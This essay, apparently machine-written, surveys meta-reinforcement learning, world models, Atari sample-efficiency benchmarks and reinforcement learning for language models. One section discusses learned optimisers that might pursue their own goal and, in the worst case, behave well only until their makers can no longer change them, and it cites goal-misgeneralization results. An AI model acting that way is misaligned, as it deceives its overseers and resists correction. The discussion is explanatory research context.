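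Training starts with a randomly drawn task, such as a new slot machine, and blank activations. At each step the network receives the current observation, its last action, and the reward for that action, then updates its activations and chooses its next action. When an episode ends, the task restarts but the activations carry over, so the network can use what happened in earlier episodes. After a fixed number of episodes, the activations return to blank and a new task begins. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes on a task.

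The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a system that must maximize its total reward over several episodes does best if it quickly identifies the kind of task it faces. The network can therefore learn to explore without being told to.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the network learns only through changes in its activations. Wang and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 simulated two-armed slot machines, with 100 pulls on each, and then tested it on 300 new ones. It lost less reward to wrong choices than two standard algorithms written for such problems, though more than the best known method. A network trained without the reward as an input performed no better than chance, which confirms that the first network was using rewards to learn within each task.

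They also trained networks on machines whose two payout rates add up to 100 percent, such as the 90/10 machine. These networks did better on such machines than a network trained on unrelated arms. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network fully optimised by this kind of training mimics the best possible policy for its family of tasks. On the 90/10 machine, such a network would act on the probabilities in the middle column of the table.

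The networks could also learn to give up reward to get information. In one experiment, nine arms paid 1, one arm paid 5, and an eleventh paid at most 1, but its exact payout identified the arm that paid 5. Given five pulls, the network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then collect 5 four times. DQN explored by occasionally taking a random action, which would rarely produce that sequence.

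Duan and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 small mazes, which it saw only as images, with two episodes in each. In new mazes, it took an average of 52 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second, because it usually remembered where the target was. Sometimes it forgot and searched again.

The outer loop was unreliable. Wang and colleagues built a version of Harlow's experiment with pictures in place of objects. The successful networks chose correctly from the second round onwards, as the monkeys had, but even with the better of two designs, only 43 percent of training runs learned to do this. Duan and colleagues found a similar weakness on machines with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where their network earned 439 and the best method earned 464. The same network caught up when they trained it to copy that method's choices, so it was capable of the better strategy, but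 trial and error in the outer loop had failed to find it.

### MAML: a better place to start

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which keeps the ordinary update rule and trains the starting weights. It looks for weights θ from which one or two updates are enough to learn a new task.

The inner loop tries task i with the weights θ and measures the loss Lᵢ, which in reinforcement learning is the reward with its sign reversed. It then makes one update:

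θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step away from it. The outer loop tries the task again with the updated weights θ′ᵢ, and changes θ to make the loss after the update as small as possible across all tasks:

minimise Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ), by repeating θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Here β is the outer loop's step size. Ordinary pretraining would minimise Σ Lᵢ(θ), the loss before the update, and the two aims can lead to very different starting points. Suppose a model has a single weight and there are two tasks, with losses

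L₁ = (θ − 1)² and L₂ = 4(θ + 1)²

With α = 0.1, one update covers 80 percent of the distance to the answer in task 2 but only 20 percent in task 1. It is therefore better to start near the answer to task 1, which the model learns slowly, and rely on the update to learn task 2.

| Starting weight | Total loss before learning | Total loss after one update |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6, best for pretraining | 3.2 | 1.66 |
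| 0.6, best for MAML | 10.4 | 0.51 |

The model with MAML's starting weights performs three times worse than the other model before learning and three times better afterwards, so a tester who measured both only before learning would wrongly rank it lower.

Finn and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated robot that had to run either forwards or backwards and could learn which direction only from the reward. Its average score was −51 with the starting weights, 293 after one update and 316 after three. Each update used 20 episodes of 200 steps.

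Both approaches learn quickly, but MAML changes the weights, so an engineer can compare copies of the model saved before and after. An RL²-type network has the same weights at the end of a session as at the start. In the levels that Pacchiardi and colleagues use, the RL²-type network is a CL1 system, which adapts within a session, while a model that keeps making MAML updates after release is at CL3.

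### Copying the process of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, replaced trial and error in the outer loop with imitation. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded every attempt, from the first clumsy ones to the last good ones. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next action in these records from the actions and rewards before it. Because the recorded behaviour improves over time, the transformer can predict it accurately only by inferring what an improving learner would do next.

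One of Laskin and colleagues' tasks takes place in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. The system must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and its only sign of finding either is a reward. The key and door can be placed in 81 × 81 = 6,561 ways. They collected 2,000 learning histories for this task and 4,000 for a visually richer water maze. After training on these histories, the transformer improved with practice on new arrangements while its weights stayed fixed. A transformer trained only on the finished behaviour of experts mostly failed to improve, because the records it copied contained no searching.

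The number of training tasks mattered a great deal. After training on 1, 9 or 18 arrangements of key and door, the transformer did not learn on new ones. With 37 to 151, it learned a little in 300 episodes, and it did best with 1,212 and 2,424. Presumably a system can memorise the answers to a few tasks, and needs a general method only when there are too many to memorise.

The transformer can also learn faster than the algorithm it copies. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each history, which made the improvement between successive episodes larger, and the transformer reproduced this faster progress on new tasks.

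### AdA and its 10⁴⁰ tasks

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) applied the approach of RL² at a much larger scale. Their system, AdA, acts in a simulated three-dimensional world with a first-person view. Each task has a goal and a set of rules. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and other objects appear. Some rules are hidden, so AdA has to experiment to discover them. By combining goals, rules and landscapes, the team could generate more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

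In training, AdA had between one and six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and it kept its memory from one attempt to the next. Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to teach it anything, so the team's software kept selecting tasks at the edge of what AdA could do. AdA used a transformer as its memory. A plain recurrent network of the kind used in 2016 could not adapt in this world.

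The team then fixed AdA's weights and tested it on tasks they had designed by hand and kept out of training. AdA typically used its first attempts to discover the hidden rules and later ones to improve its solution. Six attempts of the maximum length take only four minutes in total. In the team's tests, AdA adapted about as quickly as people who had practised in the same world.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

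Language models can adapt to what is in their context window without this kind of meta-training. But they are often poor at deliberate exploration, and ordinary reinforcement learning can make that worse by rewarding a single successful routine. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adapted RL² to a language model with four billion weights. Their system, LaMer, gets three attempts at each training task. After a failed attempt, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is added to the context for the next attempt.

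LaMer's reward for an action includes a share of what it earns in later attempts:

G = reward from the rest of this attempt + 0.6 × reward from the next + 0.36 × reward from the one after

Suppose a model's first attempt at a game of Minesweeper fails but shows where the mines are, and its second succeeds. Ordinary training gives the first attempt no credit, but LaMer gives it 60 percent of the reward for the win, so the model learns that an informative failure is useful.

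Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. Each method used the same number of attempts per weight update.

| Task | Training | Solved at first attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
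| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, a simulated online shop | ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

The ordinary model hardly benefits from a second or third attempt. LaMer does worse than the ordinary model at first on two of the three tasks, but is clearly ahead by the second attempt. Training LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts had to be run one after another.

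Two projects from 2026 extend this approach. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models in settings with other agents, where the model has to identify and exploit an opponent's habits. They scored only the last of several episodes, so a model could lose earlier ones to learn something and still score well. *Meta-TTL* (2026) describes two loops. The inner loop rewrites the agent's written instructions after each attempt. The outer loop revises the instructions for doing this rewriting, and keeps a revision only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks. People can read these instructions, unlike a recurrent network's activations.

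Language models have made the inner loop easier to build, since a model that can read its own notes doesn't have to learn how to store information from scratch. But LaMer's advantage was measured with small models on games and simulated chores, so it doesn't show how much meta-training would add to a much stronger model.

### What the speed costs and where it stops

A count of the samples used on a new task leaves out the outer loop, which is usually far larger.

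| System | Experience in the outer loop | Experience on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two-armed machines | 2 million pulls | 100 pulls |
| Duan and colleagues, slot machines | up to 250 million pulls | 10 to 500 pulls |
| Finn and colleagues, running robot | up to 400,000 episodes, plus those after each inner update | 20 episodes per update |
| Laskin and colleagues, key and door | about 4 million episodes | up to hundreds of episodes |
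| AdA | at least 4 billion steps | a few minutes |

If each of AdA's steps is one decision, 4 billion steps take about 17 years of simulated time. The version of Laskin's system in the table learned from 2,048 tasks with 2,000 episodes each. On each new task, the system can save at most the 2,000 episodes that the ordinary algorithm would have needed, so it must learn at least 2,048 new tasks before it saves any experience overall. That much training isn't worthwhile for a laboratory with one robot and one job, but it is tiny per user for a company that trains a model once and copies it to millions of users.

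The speed also depends on new tasks being like the old ones. Wang and colleagues found that a network trained on machines with linked arms did worse on machines with independent arms than a network trained on independent arms. In the two-armed example, the learner that assumes the 90/10 rule might face a machine whose left arm pays 60 percent of the time and whose right arm pays 80 percent. It counts every win on the left as strong evidence for the left arm. Since that arm wins more often than it loses, the learner can keep choosing it forever, increasingly certain that it is the better arm. If the learner chooses at random whenever the evidence is balanced, it settles permanently on the worse arm about 23 percent of the time. A learner that assumed nothing and gave a bonus to arms it had seldom tried would eventually find the better one.

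How alike the tasks must be has to be found by experiment, and some results are encouraging. Laskin and colleagues trained systems on ten-armed machines where the reward was usually under an odd-numbered arm, then tested them on machines where it was usually under an even-numbered one. The RL² network failed, but Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the hand-written algorithm it had copied. LaMer solved between 89 and 100 percent of new household tasks of the four types it had trained on. It did worse on two types it had not trained on, solving 81 and 50 percent, but the model with ordinary training solved only 58 and 36 percent. AdA's designers addressed the problem by making the training tasks as varied as they could, though all of them take place in one simulated world with one system of rules.

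### Testing a frozen model that still learns

Unlike the frozen policies of the 2010s, these systems change their behavior during a session even though their weights are fixed, and a tester can't try every history that might affect that behavior. Each pull on a two-armed slot machine has four possible outcomes, a win or a loss on either arm. That makes about a million possible histories after ten pulls and about 10⁶⁰ after a hundred.

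Many standard tests clear the memory before each question. On such a test, LaMer would score 44 percent on Minesweeper and rank below the ordinary model. A user who let it try three times in one session would see a success rate of 74 percent. If the task were one a developer wanted to prevent, such as breaking into a computer, the test would make the model look safer than it is.

Sessions can also run longer than any in training. Duan and colleagues trained their maze network with two episodes per maze, then tested it with five. In small mazes its average route grew from 39 steps in the second episode to 44 in the fifth, but it still reached the target more than 99 percent of the time. The change was harmless here, but they could learn that only by running the longer test.

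A fault in such a system may be quick or slow to correct, depending on which loop produced it. Clearing the system's memory immediately removes a bad habit it picked up during a session. But if the outer loop has trained it to learn the wrong lessons, the habit will come back in the next session, and a lasting correction may need more of the slow training.

### Could the inner loop acquire its own goal?

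In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues raised the more general worry that if training produces a network with its own learning or search procedure, that procedure might pursue an objective different from the reward. The outer loop selects for behaviour on the training tasks, so any internal objective that produces the same behaviour there does equally well. Suppose a delivery cart is rewarded for collecting parcels, and in every training warehouse the parcels lie beside a green door. Training could produce a cart that seeks parcels or one that seeks green doors, and no test in those warehouses would tell them apart. In the worst case Hubinger and colleagues considered, a system would understand that it was in training and behave well only until its makers could no longer change it.

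One reply is that this was a conjecture, since the paper contained no experiments and the meta-learning results of the time showed something weaker. Wang and colleagues found that a network could learn a procedure different from the algorithm that trained it. Their training algorithm did no planning, yet the network's choices in one task looked like those of a planner. They noted that other interpretations were possible. The result is evidence that the network learned a new method for earning the reward, but not that it acquired a new goal.

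A wrong goal and a wrong expectation are hard to tell apart by watching behaviour. The RL² network trained on odd-numbered arms might have acquired a preference for odd numbers, or it might have expected the reward to be on those arms and needed more than 100 pulls to learn otherwise. A longer test could help distinguish them, because enough evidence should correct an expectation but would not change a preference.

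Later experiments have confirmed part of the worry. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. It had learned to pursue something other than what its designers meant to reward, and they could not have seen this from the training levels. But the experiment did not show that the program contained a search procedure with its own objective, and it involved no learning after training.

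## From 2019: learned simulators and the reuse of old experience

Meta-learning reduces the trials needed on a new task by first training the system on a great many trials of related tasks. A laboratory with one robot and one job has no related tasks, so it has to get more out of each trial. Since 2019 researchers have done this mainly by having the system learn a simulator of its surroundings and practise in it, or by training it on stored experience many more times. On the standard test, the best of these methods do as well after two hours of play as DQN did after 38 days.

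### Practising inside a prediction

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what an action will lead to. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define it as a predictor of this form:

p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action)

The algorithms of Kearns and Singh and of Azar and colleagues also estimated such probabilities, but they kept a separate entry for each combination of state and action. A world model is usually a neural network, so it can predict reasonably well in a situation missing from its training data if the data included similar ones. Its "state" is often a summary of several recent images, because a single image doesn't show, for example, which way a ball is moving.

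The system first acts in the real environment and records what happens. It then trains the world model to predict those records and practises inside the model, where trials require only computation. When it returns to the real environment, its improved policy leads it into new situations. It uses data from these situations to correct the model, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the warehouse cart has driven from the loading door to aisle 3 and, on another day, from aisle 3 to the charger, but has never gone from the door to the charger in one trip. Using a world model fitted to both drives, it can practise a hundred variations of the full trip without moving.

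*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) applied this loop to video games with a system called SimPLe. In each of 15 rounds, SimPLe played 6,400 real steps, refitted its world model and practised inside it. Including the steps it played before the first round, it used 102,400 real steps, or 114 minutes of play. It also used about 15 million simulated steps, nearly 150 for every real one.

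Errors in the model limit how far ahead such practice can run. If each predicted step has a 2 percent chance of going seriously wrong, a 15-step simulation stays right 74 percent of the time, but a 100-step simulation does so only 13 percent of the time. Designers therefore often start from a real situation in the records and simulate a short stretch from there. DreamerV3, a widely used world-model system from 2023, simulates 15 steps at a time.

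Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, measured these errors in Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game. An existing world model predicted every part of the next picture correctly only 47 percent of the time. It typically erred by duplicating a creature or making it vanish. Kim and colleagues changed the last stage of prediction so that the model could copy objects from the previous picture instead of drawing them from scratch, which raised the figure to 51 percent. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because some creatures move at random.

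### Getting more out of old records

DQN already stored its experience and trained on each step about eight times. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a program that reuses its experience much more. BBF makes eight training updates for every step of play, 32 times DQN's rate, and uses a much larger network.

BBF periodically resets part of its network to limit the overfitting to early experience that such heavy reuse can cause. Every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play, it sets the last layers back to random values and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values. It keeps the stored experience, so the network relearns from the whole record and the early part no longer dominates. After each reset, BBF also raises the discount factor γ from 0.97 to 0.997, which lengthens its effective horizon from about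 33 decisions to 333. It therefore learns the short-term consequences of its actions first, since these are easier to learn.

Old records have another weakness that replay alone can't fix. They remain accurate about what happened, but the value they imply for a situation depends on what the system did next, and it may have been playing badly. Suppose that early in training a program reached a ladder leading to a key worth 100 points, then fell off. Based on that record, the ladder seems worthless. An hour later the program can climb reliably, and if the key is three steps away and γ is 0.99, standing at the ladder is worth about 97 points.

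Re-analysis corrects the verdict without another real visit to the ladder. The system goes back to the stored situation and uses its current policy and world model to simulate what would happen now. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, average many simulated continuations, each valued at

predicted rewards over H steps + γᴴ × estimated value of the situation reached

with the usual discount on the later rewards. The world model is unreliable early in training, so at that stage the system relies on the rewards it actually received. It does the same for recent records, since the policy has hardly changed since it made them.

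A world model also lets the system search before it acts. EfficientZero V2 samples several possible actions, simulates where each might lead, and repeatedly drops the less promising ones to examine the rest more closely. On simulated robots, it evaluates 32 predicted states per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2, a planner with similar results. The policy network then trains on the outcome of the search, so it learns to pick good actions with less search. Wang and colleagues prove that the chosen action is at least as good as the policy's average choice if the estimates of the actions' values are correct.

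### Two hours of Atari

SimPLe's experiments became a standard test called Atari 100k, which covers 26 games and allows a program 100,000 decisions in each. Each decision lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames per game, 1/500 of the 200 million that DQN used. That is 111 minutes of play, roughly the practice time that the professional games tester had before setting the human scores.

Researchers put the games on a common scale:

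normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and matching the human tester gets 1. In Pong, random play scores −20.7, the tester scored 14.6, and EfficientZero V2 scored 20.8, so its scaled score is 41.5/35.3 = 1.18.

The choice of average matters a good deal. EfficientZero V2 scored 400 points in Breakout against the tester's 30.5, a normalised score of nearly 14. Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix together account for about half of its mean score. The median is not affected by such extremes but depends on only one or two games in the middle. Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest.

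| Program | Year | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, with 500 times the data | 2015 | 2.20 | 0.96 | |
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 | |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.90 | 1.16 | at least 1.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | above 1.0 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | about 1.25 |
| MeanQ-BBF, with fewer updates than BBF | 2026 | | | 0.96 |
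| ITC | 2026 | | | 1.09 |

SimPLe's median was a seventh of the human score, but scores rose sharply within three years. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which combined a world model with search and re-analysis. It was the first program to beat the human tester on both mean and median score, though it won in only 14 of the 26 games. BBF then reached a similar level by heavily reusing records of real play, without search or practice inside a simulator.

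Progress since 2024 is harder to see. Kim and colleagues describe their ITC method's score of 1.09 as a new record, but their comparison leaves out both BBF and EfficientZero V2. EfficientZero V2's 1.25 is calculated from its average score in each game, so it isn't strictly comparable with an average over separate runs, but it suggests that the 2024 program is still ahead.

In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) introduced MeanQ-BBF, which trains five BBF networks together and averages their estimates. To save computation, they made two updates per step instead of eight. With two updates, the five networks scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF network. Another method, *NASDAQ* (2026), has a mean of 0.93, less than half that of EfficientZero V2.

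### Minecraft and real robots

To get a diamond in the building game Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground, which takes thousands of decisions. DreamerV3 was the first program to learn to do this from scratch, without human demonstrations.

In 2025 Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap went further with Dreamer 4, which learned to get diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. An essay on the forum LessWrong summarises how it worked. Dreamer 4 learned a video simulator of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, which included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then practised entirely inside the simulator, using events marked in the recordings as rewards. It did substantially better than earlier systems that had learned from 100 times as much data.

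Those 2,500 hours amount to 104 days of non-stop play, so Dreamer 4 learned from a lot of data, but it avoided trial and error in the real game. When it received the players' mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of the hours, it still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. This matters because video without such records is far more plentiful.

A product could in principle change in the same way. A company could fit a simulator to a year of logs and retrain a policy in it overnight. The system would behave differently the next morning without any new user interactions, so counting those interactions would not show how much it might have changed.

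On real robots, practice times for some skills have fallen from months to hours or minutes. QT-Opt's seven robot arms took four months to learn grasping. In 2022, DayDreamer used Dreamer, which learns a world model, to train a robot dog to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. Without a world model, Smith and colleagues' robot dog learned to walk in 20 minutes, and the Open Ant robot in about an hour. The comparison with grasping exaggerates the improvement, because walking gives a robot useful feedback at nearly every step and so is easier to practise.

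World models are also useful where real experience is plentiful but rarely includes dangerous situations. According to the same LessWrong essay, the driverless-car company Waymo has driven about 200 million autonomous miles on public roads and trains its driving system on billions more in a learned simulator that generates camera and laser-sensor readings.

### How fast has sample efficiency improved?

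Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, tried to put a rate on this progress. Dorner fixed a score on a task, read off published training curves how many samples each algorithm needed to reach it, and defined

sample efficiency = 1 / samples needed

For each publication, Dorner noted the best sample efficiency achieved by that date, then fitted an exponential curve to these values. Because the data included papers that set no record, periods of stagnation also affected the curve.

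| Task | Score to reach | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, median | that of DQN | 11 months |
| | those of three improved versions of DQN | 10, 15 and 18 months |
| Simulated robots, given exact positions and speeds | several | 5 to 24 months, 11 on average |
| Simulated robots, given only images | several | 4 to 9 months, 5 on average |

BBF provides a check on the first row. On 55 Atari games, it roughly matched DQN with a five-hundredth of the data, which is about nine doublings in sample efficiency (2⁹ = 512). DQN's paper appeared in February 2015 and BBF's in May 2023, 99 months later. That gives one doubling every 11 months, the same rate Dorner had estimated two years earlier. The match is partly luck, because Schwarzer and colleagues used the interquartile mean and a slightly different set of games, but the trend clearly held until 2023.

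It is unknown whether this rate has held since. If it has, a program at the end of 2026 would match DQN with one-fifteenth of the data BBF needed, or between seven and eight minutes of play. The 2026 results above all use the full two hours, so they don't test this. Their scores suggest a slowdown, but improving the score on a fixed amount of data is a different kind of progress from reaching the same score with less data.

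The trend has to end at some point. Dorner calculated that, if it continued, one simulated walking task would need only a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible. Part of the early progress also came from tuning that nobody can repeat indefinitely. Rainbow, the successor of DQN, became more than ten times as efficient on small amounts of data when researchers changed only its settings, mainly so that it trained more often on each step.

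Over the same period, the most ambitious projects used more data. The largest number of frames used per Atari game rose from 200 million to 90 billion between 2015 and 2020, and Dorner attributes roughly half of the improvement in top scores to this growth. Better algorithms don't stop people from using more samples when samples are easy to collect.

Dorner briefly argues that sample efficiency is a useful indicator for people who study the future of employment, malicious uses of AI or its wider effects, because real-world experience is expensive, which holds back applications such as robotics. Dorner also expects that profitable applications would give companies a reason to improve sample efficiency further, though they might also produce so much data that sample efficiency mattered less. The paper doesn't discuss how faster learning would affect the time available to correct a fault.

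### Where the savings stop

A world model can't predict a reward the system has never received. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side. EfficientZero V2 scored 0 after its two hours, while the human tester scored 29.6. Practice inside a model fitted to failed crossings doesn't help, because every simulated crossing also ends without a reward. In Private Eye, a detective game with many scenes to explore, EfficientZero V2 scored 100 and the tester scored 69,571. BBF scored 25.5 in Freeway but only 40 in Private Eye.

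Atari 100k also makes this weakness look smaller than it is. Kaiser and colleagues chose its 26 games to test SimPLe because existing algorithms could already solve them, so the list leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, on which DQN had scored zero. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 games outside the list and found them significantly harder.

Most of these programs learn one game at a time, with a fresh network for each. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained one system on all 26 games, and it reached a mean of 1.10. STORM, an earlier method, had reached 1.14 with 26 separate models and twice as many weights in total. The shared system therefore saved memory, but learning from other games did not make it a better player than the separate models.

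World models show a further weakness when they have to work without the system that trained them. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained five well-known programs and froze their world models. They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game. Pong scores range from −21, for losing every point, to 21.

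| Program | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Lu and colleagues trained each program only once, but the differences are large, and they found the same pattern elsewhere. For each of the four programs they tested on all 26 games, the new policy did worse than the original in at least 22 games.

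One possible explanation is that the original program never needed an accurate simulator, because it practised in situations close to those it had just met, and new real experience soon corrected the model's errors. When the model is frozen, a new policy goes wherever the model wrongly predicts points. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the world model partway through training while the policy went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as the explanation predicts, but Simulus did not, so the explanation is incomplete.

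This is a problem for anyone who wants to test a system inside its own world model, for instance to simulate accidents too dangerous to stage. The pictures looked consistent when Lu and colleagues let the original policies play inside their own models, but when they substituted a different player, the ball disappeared, changed direction in mid-air or passed through the paddle. A test with the system's own policy could therefore reveal no problems even if the simulator was badly wrong about everything that policy tended to avoid.

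Frozen world models can do better than this. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models on 100,000 steps per game played by an expert program. Policies trained entirely inside these models reached a median of 77 percent of the program's score in the real games. But training that program had taken hundreds of millions of real interactions.

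All these methods use more computation to reduce the number of real trials they need. EfficientZero took about eight and a half hours on four graphics processors and roughly 512 ordinary processor cores to learn from two hours of play. BBF took ten hours on half of one graphics processor. Feigenbaum and colleagues' five networks used eight times as much computation as one network and scored 14 percent higher.

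Whether the simulated trials should count as experience depends on the purpose. In a reply to the LessWrong essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes considers AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest in simulation, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an essential fact about how it learns. An engineer with one fragile robot would care more about the 100 real games. The simulated games also matter to someone supervising the system, because the policy can change during any of them.

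## From 2020: language models as a head start for reinforcement learning

DQN scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge because random actions never reached a reward. Rewards would be far harder to reach for a language model that had to learn mathematics purely by trial and error. It writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks each one from about 100,000 options. If the answer to a problem is three tokens long, a model picking at random will produce it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

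Pre-training removes this obstacle. Before reinforcement learning, developers train the model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. The model may then solve a given problem on one attempt in four, so reinforcement learning only has to make those successes more common. Using earlier learning to learn something new from fewer samples is called transfer.

### Examples in the prompt

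In 2020 OpenAI showed that its language model GPT-3 could learn many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Suppose a prompt gives three labelled examples of converting a date, such as "14 March 2021 → 2021-03-14", and ends with "2 July 1998 →". A capable model learns the format from these examples and continues with "1998-07-02".

This is in-context learning, which also kept the assistant in the earlier example quoting prices in euros. The meta-learning systems of 2016 could do something similar, but only after engineers had trained them on thousands of slot machines or mazes. Ordinary text happens to provide comparable training because it is full of lists, tables and conversations whose first lines set a pattern for the rest. A model that picks up the pattern predicts the rest better.

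For lasting changes, developers still train the weights.

### Learning from preferences

It is hard to write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they compare many pairs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score s that fits those choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

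If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 88 percent of the time. The language model is then trained on the reward model's scores, which can be produced for millions of answers without anyone reading them.

The reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that people compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the language model moves away from its starting point:

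objective = average score − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL term is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the text the new model writes. A phrase the new model produces 90 times as often as the original did adds β × ln 90, or about 4.5β, to the penalty each time. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers watch the KL term during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

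### One training step on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on a piece of code. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this version:

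Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, usually 1 or 0, and G is the number of attempts. The advantage Aᵢ determines how the weights change:

change in weights ∝ Σ Aᵢ × ∇ log P(attempt i)

The gradient ∇ log P(attempt i) is the direction that makes attempt i more likely. The update follows this direction for attempts that did better than average and the opposite direction for the others.

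Suppose we ask a model for 17 × 24 and sample eight answers. Two say 408, which is right, four say 398 and two say 418. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If the model held one adjustable number for each answer, a single step of size 1 would change its probabilities like this:

| Answer | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| 408 (right) | 25% | 31% |
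| 398 | 50% | 45% |
| 418 | 25% | 24% |

In a real model, delayed credit is a problem again because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt. Reinforcing a correct solution that begins with a useless detour makes the detour more likely too.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 25 percent chance of success gets a mix of successes and failures about 90 percent of the time, while one with a 0.1 percent chance gets a mix less than 1 percent of the time. Averaged over many groups, the push on the odds of success is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A model therefore needs about eight times as many steps to reach 50 percent from 1 percent as from 10 percent, and about 76 times as many from 0.1 percent.

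### How many bits are in a reward?

Some writers have concluded from information theory that reinforcement learning must be a very slow way to train a language model. Information theory measures what we learn from an event by how surprising it was. If a model gave the right answer a probability p, being told that answer supplies −log₂p bits. A pass-or-fail result supplies on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

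For p = 0.001, the label carries −log₂0.001, or about 10 bits. The pass-or-fail result carries on average 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.00144, or about 0.011 bits, because the model nearly always fails and an expected failure provides little information.

| Chance of success p | Correct label | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
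| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

Something must be wrong with the last row. Anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether an attempt passed, so a pass-or-fail result can't carry more information than the label. The two columns aren't comparable, because −log₂p is the surprise when one particular answer turns out to be right, while H(p) is an average over both results. Suppose the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 percent. Averaged over which of them is right, the label carries 0.57 bits, and a pass-or-fail result for the most likely answer carries 0.47. With only two possible answers, the label and the result carry the same amount of information.

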